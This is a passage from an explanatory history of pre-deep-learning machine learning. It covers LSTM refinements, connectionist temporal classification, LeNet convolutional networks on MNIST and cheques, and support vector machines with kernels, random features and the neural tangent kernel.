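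The forget gate weakens the original guarantee, because each step back in time now multiplies the error signal by $f_t$. Jozefowicz and colleagues note that small random starting weights put the gate at about 0.5, which leaves about 0.1% of the signal after ten steps. Starting the bias $b_f$ at 1 puts the gate at about 0.73 and leaves 4%, while a bias of 2 leaves 28%. Gers and colleagues had recommended a positive bias in 2000, but Jozefowicz and colleagues found that many LSTM users still did not know about it fifteen years later.

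Two later changes produced the version now regarded as standard. "Peephole" connections let the gates read the cell's state even when the output gate is shut, which helps with precise timing. Alex Graves and Schmidhuber then dropped the training shortcut and used the full gradient. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) write in *LSTM* that this let programmers check the gradient by changing each weight slightly and measuring the effect, which made mistakes in the code easier to find.

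### From artificial sequences to handwriting

Even with better memory, recurrent networks were hard to train on real speech and handwriting, because the usual method required a correct answer for every time step. A transcript lists the letters in a sentence but does not mark where each one begins and ends in the recording or pen stroke. Most recognizers of the time relied on hidden Markov models, which treat the data as the product of a chain of unseen states and can find the boundaries while recognizing the letters. But these models assume that each observation depends only on the current state, which makes context hard to use.

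Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Schmidhuber's group introduced in 2006, lets a recurrent network learn from the transcript alone. At each step the network gives a probability for every letter and for an extra "blank" symbol. Choosing one symbol per step produces a path. To turn a path into text, CTC merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. The probability of a text $\ell$ is the total over all the paths $\pi$ that produce it:

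$$P(\ell \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to \ell}\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t).$$

Suppose there are three steps, the correct text is "a", and a dash stands for the blank. Six paths give the right answer: aaa, aa–, –aa, a––, –a– and ––a. The path a–a gives "aa" because the blank separates the two letters. If the network assigns "a" and the blank a probability of one half each at every step, each path has a probability of one eighth, so the six paths give the text "a" a total probability of three quarters.

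Long sequences have too many paths to list, but many paths share the same beginnings, so a program can calculate their total probability step by step without handling each one separately. Training uses backpropagation to raise the probability of the correct transcript, and the network learns on its own where to place each letter.

Fernández, Graves and Schmidhuber (2008), in *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC*, applied the combination to TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech. A single network got 24.6% of speech sounds wrong, which was not statistically different from the best published results, all from systems that used several classifiers together.

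The handwriting results of 2009 were stronger. In *A Novel Connectionist System for Unconstrained Handwriting Recognition*, Graves, Liwicki and colleagues used one LSTM layer to read each line forwards and another to read it backwards, so the network could use the context on both sides of a letter. The system recognized 79.7% of words from recorded pen movements and 74.1% from scanned pages, significantly more than a leading hidden Markov system.

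LSTM was only partly responsible for that result. The system also used CTC, a dictionary and a model of which words tend to follow one another. The researchers had also written software to straighten the lines, correct the slant and compute 25 measurements for each pen position, so the system did not work from raw data. Still, with a forget gate and a few other changes, the cell that had solved toy problems in 1997 was now part of a system that beat the established method on real handwriting. Large-scale commercial use came later.

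### Could a large search find a better cell?

By 2015 researchers had enough computing power to test whether the LSTM cell, designed on less powerful computers, was a good design. It looked arbitrary, with three gates and several other parts whose purpose was not obvious, so a better arrangement seemed likely to exist.

Greff and colleagues compared the standard cell with eight variants, each with a single change, on speech, handwriting and music. They trained 200 networks with randomly chosen settings for every combination of cell and task, or 5,400 in all. The average run took about a day, which adds up to nearly 15 years of processor time. At one floating-point operation per clock cycle, that would be about $10^{18}$ FLOP, or roughly two million times the estimate above for one run of the adding task.

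None of the eight variants was significantly better than the standard cell. Removing the peepholes did no significant harm, and neither did tying the input and forget gates together so that the cell forgets exactly as much as it takes in. Removing the forget gate or the output function $h$ made results significantly worse on all three tasks.

The search therefore supports the design reached after about a decade of revision, not the 1997 cell, which had no forget gate. The 1997 cell also had extra connections among its gates, which the equations above leave out. Greff and colleagues found that these connections did not help with speech or handwriting and made the music results worse.

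Schmidhuber worked on that study, so a separate search by Jozefowicz and colleagues, which covered a much wider range of designs, is useful corroboration. Their program kept a list of the 100 best designs, initially just LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler cell from 2014. It repeatedly altered a design at random by adding, removing or replacing operations, and discarded any new design that could not memorize five symbols. It tried 10,000 designs, of which about 1,000 passed this first test, and 230,000 combinations of design and settings.

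The table shows how some of the cells performed. The first two columns give the share of characters predicted correctly in arithmetic problems and in artificial XML, a markup language with nested tags. The last gives perplexity (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words. The networks tested on the Treebank were larger and trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to limit overfitting.

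| Cell | Arithmetic | XML | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 29.5% | 32.1% | 97.7 |
| LSTM without forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 100.8 |
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| LSTM with forget bias of 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 91.7 |
| MUT1, a cell found by the search | 92.1% | 47.5% | 94.6 |

Jozefowicz and colleagues found no design that consistently beat both LSTM and the GRU. MUT1, for example, beat standard LSTM by three percentage points on arithmetic and five on XML, but it was clearly worse at language modelling with dropout. Their main practical recommendation was to start the forget gate's bias at 1, as Gers and colleagues had advised in 2000.

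The two searches suggest that there was little left to gain from small changes to the cell, but they do not rule out a much better design. Greff and colleagues changed one part at a time. Jozefowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their search did not move far from its starting points, and the three best designs they report all resemble the GRU. Both searches considered only recurrent cells, so neither could have found the Transformer, which later replaced LSTM in most language work.

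In the same year, Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015) proposed a simpler alternative without gates in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*. Each neuron outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active. The researchers initialized each neuron's weight to itself at 1 and its weights to the other neurons at 0, and reported results comparable to LSTM's. Every active neuron therefore meets the carousel's condition, $w f'(a) = 1$, at the start of training. Training can then change the weights, whereas the 1997 cell kept its self-connection fixed at 1.0.

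## What did convolutional networks achieve on 1990s workstations?

By 1998 a convolutional network trained on one workstation-class processor could read handwritten digits with an error rate below 1%, and banks were using one to read cheques. As with the LSTM cell, much of the gain came from structure that the designers fixed before training. A convolutional network's structure suits images because neighbouring pixels are related and the same stroke can appear anywhere.

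### What an ordinary network ignores

In a fully connected network, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below, so nothing records which pixels are neighbours. As Simard and colleagues point out, scrambling the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way would leave the network's results unchanged. The network also has to learn to recognise a stroke separately in each place it might appear, which takes many weights and examples.

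*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou et al., 1998) describes how a convolutional network avoids this. Each neuron takes input only from a small patch of the image, its local receptive field. Neurons at different positions share one set of weights, so they detect the same feature, and their outputs form a feature map. Subsampling layers then lower the resolution of the maps, because a feature's exact position matters less than its rough position relative to other features.

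For a 5-by-5 receptive field, the neuron at row $i$ and column $j$ of a feature map outputs

$$y_{ij} = f\Big(b + \sum_{u=0}^{4}\sum_{v=0}^{4} w_{uv}\, x_{i+u,\,j+v}\Big).$$

The 25 weights $w_{uv}$ and the bias $b$ are the same for every $i$ and $j$. Backpropagation needs only one change. It computes a slope for each connection as if the weights were separate, then adds up the slopes of all the connections that share a weight:

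$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{uv}} = \sum_{i,j} \delta_{ij}\, x_{i+u,\,j+v}.$$

### A seven on its way through LeNet-5

LeNet-5 takes a 32 by 32 pixel image of a digit, although the digit fills at most 20 by 20 pixels. The margin allows the end of a stroke at the edge of the digit to fall in the middle of a receptive field.

The first layer has six feature maps of 28 by 28 neurons. Training determines what each map detects, but one might respond to the bar of the seven, another to its stem and a third to the ends of strokes. If all 4,704 neurons took input from the whole image, this layer would need about 4.8 million weights. Local receptive fields reduce that to 122,304 connections, and because the neurons in each map share the same weights, the layer has only 156 weights to learn, 26 for each map.

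The second layer shrinks each map to 14 by 14. Every neuron averages a 2-by-2 block, multiplies the average by a learned coefficient, adds a learned bias and applies an S-shaped function. If the seven moves one pixel to the right, its pattern moves one position in the first layer but only half a position in the second.

The third layer has 16 maps of 10 by 10. Its neurons combine patches from several maps in the layer below, so each neuron covers a 14-by-14 area of the image and can detect a corner where two strokes meet. Most of the 16 maps draw on only three or four of the six maps below, which saves connections and forces different maps to learn different features. Another subsampling layer reduces the 16 maps to 5 by 5.

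Each of the next 120 neurons covers the whole image, so the network can combine features from different parts of it. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a seven, which can be recognized by a horizontal stroke that ends at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and a roughly vertical stroke that ends near the bottom. A layer of 84 neurons follows. Each of the ten output units then measures how far those 84 values are from a stylized 7-by-12 picture of its digit, which the designers drew by hand. The network chooses the digit with the smallest distance.

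| Layer | Size | Learned weights | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 6 maps of 28 × 28 | 156 | 122,304 |
| Subsampling | 6 maps of 14 × 14 | 12 | 5,880 |
| Convolution | 16 maps of 10 × 10 | 1,516 | 156,000 |
| Subsampling | 16 maps of 5 × 5 | 32 | 2,000 |
| Convolution | 120 neurons | 48,120 | 48,120 |
| Fully connected | 84 neurons | 10,164 | 10,164 |
| Output | 10 units | none | 840 |

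The network has 60,000 weights and about 345,000 connections in total. The first four layers contain 83% of the connections but only 3% of the weights. The published figure of 156,000 connections for the second convolution looks like a mistake, since 1,516 weights applied at 100 positions make 151,600.

Small receptive fields reduce the arithmetic in a convolutional network. Weight sharing reduces the number of weights the network has to learn from examples, and so the amount of data it needs. It doesn't reduce the arithmetic further, because every connection still requires a multiplication and an addition.

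### What backpropagation added to the Neocognitron

The architecture came from neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found neurons in the cat's visual system that respond to edges of a particular orientation in a small part of the visual field. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) based a network on their account of the visual cortex. Layers of "S-cells", which detected features using the same weights at every position, alternated with layers of "C-cells". A C-cell responded whenever at least one S-cell in its neighbourhood responded strongly, so a small shift of the pattern made little difference to its response.

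The Neocognitron learned from unlabelled patterns. For each pattern, the program strengthened the connections between the most strongly responding S-cells and their active inputs. It made the same change to every other cell in the same map. Fukushima showed it the digits 0 to 4 on a 16-by-16 grid, 20 times each. A different output cell then responded to each digit, even when the digit was shifted or moderately distorted.

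Fukushima's network recognized all ten digits only when he adjusted the settings and presented the patterns with care, and small deviations spoiled the result. He suspected that 24 maps per layer were too few, but his computer lacked the memory for more.

The Neocognitron's learning rule does not aim at correct classification, so a map can become very good at detecting a feature that does not help to tell a 3 from an 8. Backpropagation adjusts the weights in every layer, including the first, to reduce the final error. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), Le Cun, Boser and colleagues name this as the notable difference from the Neocognitron. Their network also differed in this way from the AT&T group's earlier digit reader, whose first layers had weights chosen by hand. Speech researchers similarly combined backpropagation with weight sharing in time-delay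 networks, which share weights along time only.

The 1989 network had 98,442 connections but just 2,578 weights. The group had used Optimal Brain Damage to derive it from an earlier network with four times as many weights. It misread 3.4% of a test set of handwritten and printed digits, and all the errors were on handwritten ones. It had to leave 9% of the handwritten digits unclassified to reduce errors on them to 1%. The 9% is slightly too low, because the group set the rejection thresholds using the test set itself. The network had little room to improve on this data, because about half of its errors came from digits that earlier software had cut out badly, and another quarter from wrong labels.

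### The 1998 comparison on MNIST

LeCun and colleagues built MNIST because an existing government collection had training digits from Census Bureau employees but test digits from high-school students, whose writing was much harder to read. MNIST mixes the two sources, and no student contributed to both the training and the test images.

The table gives the error rates of the neural networks compared. The weight counts for the fully connected networks follow from their layer sizes.

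| Network | Weights | Error | Error with distorted training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 300 hidden neurons | 239,000 | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Fully connected, 1,000 hidden neurons | 795,000 | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Fully connected, hidden layers of 300 and 100 | 267,000 | 3.05% | 2.5% |
| Fully connected, hidden layers of 1,000 and 150 | 937,000 | 2.95% | 2.45% |
| LeNet-1 | 2,600 | 1.7% | – |
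| LeNet-4 | 17,000 | 1.1% | – |
| LeNet-5 | 60,000 | 0.95% | 0.8% |
| Boosted LeNet-4 (three networks) | 51,000 | – | 0.7% |

LeNet-1, which has the 1989 network's design, made little more than half as many errors as the best fully connected network trained on the same undistorted images, with less than 1% as many weights. It also needed less arithmetic than any of the fully connected networks, about 100,000 multiply-adds per image. Tripling the size of fully connected networks barely helped, but larger convolutional networks did clearly better. The group had sized LeNet-1 for the few thousand zip-code digits available in 1989. Nobody considered a network as complex as LeNet-5 then, because it would have needed too much training time and more data than was available.

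Boosting trains several networks on one another's mistakes. The first of three LeNet-4 networks was trained normally. The second was trained on a set of images, half of which the first had misclassified, and the third on images where the first two disagreed. LeNet-4 made so few errors that the group had to generate distorted images to find enough misclassified ones. Running the combined system took only about 1.75 times as much computation as running a single network, because the second and third networks ran only when the first was unsure.

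The order at the bottom of the table is uncertain. LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 0.1 percentage points, which is about as large as the gap between boosted LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, roughly ten images out of 10,000.

Using software to straighten slanted digits beforehand cut the error of the 300-neuron fully connected network from 4.7% to 1.6%, slightly below LeNet-1's error on unstraightened digits. Simple hand-coded preprocessing could therefore achieve much of what convolution did, at least on digits. But its designer had to know in advance that slant was the problem, and straightening does not help with a stray mark or a badly centred digit. LeCun and colleagues estimate that LeNet-5 could handle changes in size of up to a factor of two and rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

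### More data, real and artificial

LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 examples to test whether more data would improve its accuracy. The results suggested that an even larger training set would improve it further, even though the architecture already had so much knowledge of images built in.

Because collecting more digits was expensive, "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998) supplemented its 60,000 training images with 540,000 more, made by randomly shifting, scaling, squeezing and slanting the originals. The new images needed no hand labeling, because these distortions didn't change which digit an image showed. The error rate fell from 0.95% to 0.8%. Training still consisted of 1.2 million presentations, so the network saw each image only about twice instead of 20 times. The greater variety of images therefore reduced the error without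 increasing training compute, apart from the small amount needed to distort the images.

Simard and colleagues extended this in 2003 with elastic distortions, which imitate the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. Their program gives every pixel a random horizontal and vertical displacement, then blurs the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together. Each new pixel takes its brightness from the place in the original image that its displacement points to. A moderate amount of blurring bends the digit as if it were drawn on rubber, while too little breaks it up into noise and too much only shifts it as a whole.

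| Network (2003) | No distortion | Shifts, slants and similar | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 800 hidden neurons | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional | – | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The convolutional network was simpler than LeNet-5. It had two convolutional layers, with 5 and 50 maps, followed by 100 hidden neurons and ten outputs. It had no separate subsampling layers, because each convolution skipped every other position.

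The fully connected results are at least as informative as the record of 0.4%, because they improved without a new architecture or extra data. In 1998 a fully connected network with 1,000 hidden neurons had an error of 4.5% on undistorted images. Five years later, one with 800 reached 1.6%. Simard and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from faster hardware, which let them make hundreds of passes through the data instead of the 10 to 20 of 1998, and from cross-entropy, an error function that made training quicker. Cross-entropy probably explains only part of the drop. In the one direct comparison, on elastic distortions, it reduced the error from 0.9% to 0.7%.

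The 1998 comparison therefore seems to have overstated the value of convolution. In 1998 the best fully connected network made about three times as many errors as LeNet-5. In 2003, when both kinds of network trained for longer on the same distorted images, the ratio was about 1.8. Convolution still helped, but part of its earlier lead came from performing better after short training, which mattered most to people with slow computers.

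### Reading cheques

A bank cheque is harder to read than an MNIST digit because the software first has to find the amount and then separate characters that may touch. The AT&T system first picked out areas of the cheque that might contain the amount in numerals. It cut each area into pieces of ink in many different ways. LeNet-5 then scored every piece as each of 95 printable characters or as rubbish. A grammar ruled out sequences that could not be an amount of money, and the system chose the remaining reading with the lowest total penalty.

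Banks considered such a machine worth buying if it could read half of the cheques with no more than 1% errors and leave the rest to human operators. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly with the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to a larger recognition network trained on more data, and partly to better use of the grammar and a framework that made the system easier to adjust.

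NCR, which made equipment for banks and then belonged to AT&T, built the system into its cheque readers, and several US banks had used it since June 1996. The number of cheques it read is less certain. The 1998 paper gives the volume as millions per day in three places and millions per month in another. LeCun later estimated that the system read 10% to 20% of all US cheques. Fortune (2025) also reports that it reached this range "at one point", but may be repeating his figure.

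### Why a working product changed few minds

The team broke up just as the product succeeded, as LeCun told Mitchell in an interview for *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field. When AT&T split in 1996, the researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers who had developed the recognizer went to Lucent Technologies, and NCR became a separate company. NCR also received the patent on convolutional networks, which expired in 2007. LeCun says nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was. He could no longer work on the project and spent about five years on compressing scanned documents. The technical work was finished in 1996, but the paper took another two years to write, and by then the winter had set in.

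He also argues that researchers, who had no satisfactory account of why neural networks worked, chose methods that were easier to analyse over one that performed better. He is an interested party, and the results in the 1998 paper gave outsiders a reason not to switch. Many methods could reach respectable accuracy when data was plentiful, and support vector machines came close to LeNet-5 without any built-in knowledge of images. For many researchers, a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point in digit recognition would hardly have justified learning a difficult technique.

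Convolutional networks were also awkward to program. Neurons near the border of a layer connect to fewer neurons in the layer above than those in the middle do, which complicates the backward pass. Simard and colleagues avoided this by starting from the upper layer, where every neuron has the same number of inputs. This slowed the program by less than 20%. They also warned that programming errors could be hard to notice, because a network sometimes learned reasonably well despite them.

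Many computer vision researchers still doubted convolutional networks after the winter ended. LeCun told Mitchell about a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. By his account, it matched or beat the best existing results and ran fifty times faster than its nearest rival, but a leading vision conference rejected the paper after three very negative reviews. One objection was that there was no point in learning features that a programmer could build in. A machine-learning conference accepted the same work in 2012.

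### Why the images stayed small

The vision researchers had some reason to be indifferent to digits, because nobody in the 1990s could show that the method worked on large photographs. The computation in a convolutional layer grows in proportion to the number of pixels. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 64 times as many pixels as LeNet-5's input, so training on 60,000 such images would have taken four to six months instead of two to three days.

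Photographs also vary far more than digits, so a network needs more examples to learn from. The ImageNet contest that changed opinion in 2012 provided 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, about 22 times as many images as MNIST. Twenty passes through that many photographs would have taken the 1998 processor roughly eight to eleven years, even with a network with no more feature maps than LeNet-5. No labelled collection of that kind existed at the time, so a faster computer alone would not have been enough.

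## Why did kernel methods overtake neural networks?

Kernel methods overtook neural networks because they were easier to train, had a clearer theory and usually did at least as well on small datasets. A kernel method compares examples through a similarity function instead of learning layers of features. The best-known one, the support vector machine (SVM), came from the same AT&T laboratories as LeNet-5. One of its inventors, Bernhard Boser, also worked on the 1989 digit network and the ANNA chip.

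### The widest margin

When a straight line can separate two classes of points, infinitely many lines usually can. An SVM chooses the line farthest from the nearest points of both classes, so a new point can differ a little from the training points and still fall on the correct side.

Give each training point $x_k$ a label $y_k$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and let the line be the set of points where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. With more than two coordinates, the line becomes a flat surface, or hyperplane. If $w$ and $b$ are scaled so that $w \cdot x + b$ is $\pm 1$ at the nearest points, those points lie at a distance $1/\|w\|$ from the line. The widest margin therefore comes from solving

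$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_k (w \cdot x_k + b) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } k.$$

The nearest points are called support vectors, and they alone determine the line, so deleting any other training point doesn't change the solution. The solution is a weighted sum of the training points, $w = \sum_k \alpha_k y_k x_k$, in which only support vectors have a non-zero weight $\alpha_k$.

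Vladimir Vapnik had solved this problem by 1965, but only for classes that a hyperplane can separate perfectly. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to data with overlapping classes or wrong labels. Their "soft margin" lets each point violate its condition by some amount $\xi_k$, at a price. In its simplest form, the problem becomes

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_k \xi_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_k (w \cdot x_k + b) \ge 1 - \xi_k, \quad \xi_k \ge 0.$$

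A large $C$ makes violations expensive, and a small $C$ accepts more of them in return for a wider margin.

### The kernel trick

Many classification problems have no good straight boundary. For example, if class A contains the points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and class B contains $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, no line separates the two classes. Adding the product $x_1 x_2$ as a third coordinate lets a plane separate them, because the product is $1$ for both points in A and $-1$ for both in B.

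The number of such products grows very quickly. For a 16-by-16 image, Cortes and Vapnik put the number of coordinates at about 33,000 for products of two pixels and about $10^{16}$ for products of seven. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, found a way to use these coordinates without computing them. Training and classification both need only the dot products between points, and for some sets of coordinates a simple formula gives the dot product directly. This formula is the kernel. For two-dimensional points and products of degree 2,

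$$K(x, z) = (x \cdot z + 1)^2 = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(z),$$

$$\phi(x) = \left(1,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_2,\ x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1 x_2\right).$$

The same trick works for seven-pixel products: take the dot product of two images, add 1 and raise the result to the seventh power. The classifier then computes

$$D(x) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, y_k\, K(x_k, x) + b$$

and chooses class A if $D(x)$ is positive and class B if it is negative.

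In the four-point example, the kernel of each point with itself is $(2+1)^2 = 9$, and its kernel with each of the other three is 1. By symmetry all four points are support vectors with the same weight $\alpha$, and $b$ is zero. At $(1,1)$ the classifier gives $\alpha(9 + 1 - 1 - 1) = 8\alpha$, which has to equal 1, so $\alpha$ is $1/8$. For a new point $(2,3)$, the kernel values are 36 and 16 with the points in A and 0 and 4 with those in B. Then

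$$D = \frac{36 + 16 - 0 - 4}{8} = 6,$$

and the point belongs to class A. Multiplying out the general formula gives $D(x) = x_1 x_2$, so training has picked out the one useful product from the six coordinates.

Another popular choice, the Gaussian kernel $K(x,z) = e^{-\|x-z\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$, is 1 when $x$ and $z$ are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It corresponds to a feature space with infinitely many coordinates.

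### What made SVMs attractive

Training an SVM means solving a quadratic problem that has no local minima, which are solutions better than any nearby but worse than the best overall. Boser and colleagues considered this an important advantage over methods whose results depend on the starting point. Neural networks have no such guarantee, but LeCun and colleagues found in 1998 that local minima did little harm in practice. They called the reason "somewhat of a theoretical mystery", and were also puzzled that networks with so many weights made so few errors on new data.

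A short argument links an SVM's error on new data to its number of support vectors. Suppose we remove one training example, retrain the SVM and test it on that example. If the example was not a support vector, removing it does not move the boundary, so the SVM still classifies it correctly. Only support vectors can produce errors, so when we repeat the test for every example, the error rate is at most the share of training examples that are support vectors. Vapnik's theorem turns this into a limit on the expected error for new examples, provided the SVM can separate the training data perfectly. The limit does not depend on the number of coordinates, so even $10^{16}$ of them need not cause overfitting.

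The limit on the error rate held in Cortes and Vapnik's experiments, but it was loose. Their classifier for the digit 9 on MNIST had 2,765 support vectors among 60,000 training examples, which gave a limit of 4.6%, but it misclassified only 63 of 10,000 test images, or 0.63%. The theory gave researchers reason to take high-dimensional classifiers seriously, but they could not use it to predict which of two good methods would do better.

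SVMs also had few settings to choose, mainly the kernel and $C$. LeNet-5 needed a size for every layer, a choice of which maps to connect, and a training schedule that reduced the step size in stages through five values. This difference mattered in a benchmark at AT&T, where Cortes and Vapnik had only two weeks, enough to try one type of SVM. They chose a fourth-degree polynomial based on their experience with a smaller dataset. The SVM misread 1.1% of the test digits, the same as LeNet-4, which the neural-network group had developed through a series of experiments.

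Training was also quick. Boser and colleagues used several thousand postal digits and needed less than five minutes of processor time to find the boundary for each of the ten digits. The 1989 network had taken three days on similar data, though probably on a slower machine. Cortes and Vapnik report that their SVMs trained faster than LeNet-1 even in the worst case.

### Results on handwritten digits

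Cortes and Vapnik's smaller dataset had 7,300 training and 2,000 test digits from US mail. The table shows the results for polynomial kernels of different degrees and the average number of support vectors per classifier.

| Degree | Error | Support vectors | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 200 | 256 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 127 | about 33,000 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 148 | about $10^6$ |
| 4 | 4.3% | 165 | about $10^9$ |
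| 7 | 4.3% | 190 | about $10^{16}$ |

Going from degree 3 to degree 7 multiplied the number of coordinates by about ten billion without raising the error. On this dataset, LeNet-1 had an error of 5.1%, and the best network with a single hidden layer had 6.6%. The comparison with LeNet-1 is less impressive than it looks, because Cortes and Vapnik had centred, straightened and smoothed the digits first, and the gap between 5.1% and their 4.3% is only 16 digits.

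On MNIST, the 1998 comparison by LeCun and colleagues included several kinds of SVM:

| SVM | Error | Multiply-adds per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1.4% | about 14 million |
| Cortes and Vapnik's version | 1.1% | about 14 million |
| Reduced-set | 1.1% | 650,000 |
| Virtual | 1.0%, later 0.8% | about 28 million |

LeNet-5, with an error of 0.95%, needed about 400,000 multiply-adds. The SVM's cost follows from its design. Cortes and Vapnik's ten classifiers had 18,162 support vectors between them, and comparing a new digit with each takes 784 multiply-adds, one per pixel:

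$$18{,}162 \times 784 \approx 14 \text{ million}.$$

A neural network condenses its training data into a fixed number of weights, whereas an SVM has to keep its support vectors, whose number grows with the dataset on hard problems.

Christopher Burges's reduced-set method replaces the support vectors with a much smaller set of artificial points that give nearly the same boundary. It cut the computation needed for classification by a factor of about 22, equal to over seven years of hardware progress at one doubling every 20 months. Bernhard Schölkopf's virtual SVM method puts some knowledge of images back into the classifier by training an SVM, making slightly shifted copies of its support vectors and training again on the enlarged set. LeCun's results table in *MNIST handwritten digit database* lists a 0.56% error rate for a 2002 virtual SVM by Dennis DeCoste and Schölkopf, which used shifts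 of up to two pixels on straightened digits. That beat every network in the 1998 comparison. Simard and colleagues' convolutional network reached 0.4% a year later.

For a researcher without a specialized architecture, the most important comparison was between a regular SVM and a fully connected network, since neither uses the arrangement of the pixels. In 1998 the SVM had an error rate of 1.4%, less than half the 2.95% of the best fully connected network trained on the same undistorted images. By the mid-2000s the gap had almost closed. A lecture by LeCun lists fully connected networks at 1.53% and 1.60%, against 1.40% for the SVM. As with convolution, some of the SVM's early lead was probably due to the networks' short training.

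By then SVMs had spread well beyond digit recognition. A tutorial by Burges already listed applications to recognizing objects and speakers, finding faces in photographs and sorting texts by topic.

### Toys on a turntable

LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) tested both methods on larger and more varied images in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*. They used a pair of cameras to photograph 50 toys on a turntable, ten from each of five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. They painted all the toys the same green so that only shape could identify them. They used images of five toys from each category for training and images of the other five for testing, so the classifiers had to recognize toys that were not in the training images.

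The dataset is called NORB, and its simplest version had 24,300 training pairs of 96-by-96-pixel images on plain backgrounds. A convolutional network with about 90,000 weights misclassified 6.6% of the test pairs. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel had not finished training on the full images after several days, so the researchers gave it smaller inputs. Its error was 12.6% on single images of 32 by 32 pixels and 13.3% on a summary of 95 numbers per pair. Copying the label of the most similar training image gave an error of 18.4%.

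These inputs make the comparison uneven, because the network saw both images at full resolution. LeCun had also invented the winning method. But he and his colleagues point out that this version favoured methods that match whole images, since the objects were centred and the lighting was the same in training and testing.

The SVM had more difficulty as the dataset grew. Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the toys produced 243,000 training pairs, too many to train the SVM on. The network's error rose only slightly, to 7.1%, but reached 16.7% on the hardest version, which had cluttered backgrounds and other objects nearby.

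The network needed surprisingly little computation. It trained for about 250,000 steps at 3.9 million multiply-adds each, or roughly

$$3.9 \times 10^6 \times 250{,}000 \times 6 \approx 6 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOP},$$

only about twice the training compute of LeNet-5. A kernel method could save computation on a few thousand digits and still be the more expensive choice on a few tens of thousands of photographs.

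### Where the method breaks

An SVM's training problem involves the kernel of every pair of training examples, which makes $n^2$ values for $n$ examples. For MNIST, at 8 bytes each, these take

$$60{,}000^2 \times 8 \approx 29 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

A full kernel matrix would need about 470 gigabytes for the enlarged NORB set and about 13.5 terabytes for the 1.3 million images of the ImageNet contest. Storing each pair only once halves these figures, but the storage still grows with the square of the number of images.

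Early SVM programs avoided holding the whole matrix in memory by working in chunks. They trained on one portion of the data, kept its support vectors, added the examples from the next portion that violated the margin, and trained again. *Using Analytic QP and Sparseness to Speed Training of Support Vector Machines* describes John Platt's sequential minimal optimization, which takes this approach to its limit by changing only two of the weights $\alpha_k$ at a time, using a simple formula to find their best values. It was 1.7 times as fast as a good chunking method on MNIST. Such methods solve the memory problem, but the program still has to compute a great many kernel values.

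Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, replaced the exact kernel with an approximation. For a Gaussian kernel, one of their two methods draws $D$ random vectors $\omega_i$ from a normal distribution and $D$ random angles $b_i$, and represents each example by

$$z(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\big(\cos(\omega_1 \cdot x + b_1),\ \dots,\ \cos(\omega_D \cdot x + b_D)\big).$$

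The dot product $z(x) \cdot z(x')$ is then close to $K(x, x')$, and the approximation improves as $D$ grows. A fast linear method can learn from these features with computation that grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$. The second method lays random grids over the data and treats two examples as similar if they often fall in the same cell.

Lecture slides from Columbia University reproduce results on 522,000 examples of forest-cover data. A standard SVM program reached an error of 2.2% after 44 hours. The random grids reached the same error in 25 minutes, about 100 times faster. But the cosine features took 71 minutes and had an error of 11.6%, so the speed-up depended heavily on whether the approximation suited the data.

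Random cosine features amount to a neural network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random. Training adjusts only the second set, so the problem has no local minima, but the features never adapt to the task, unlike those in a convolutional network.

### The neural tangent kernel

Kernel theory later helped explain neural networks themselves. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that a network with extremely wide layers behaves during training like a kernel method. In such a network each weight needs to move only a tiny distance from its initial value, so the output $f$ changes almost in proportion to the changes in the weights. The similarity between two inputs is then

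$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_i}\, \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_i},$$

which they named the neural tangent kernel. In the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled weights, it stays fixed throughout training.

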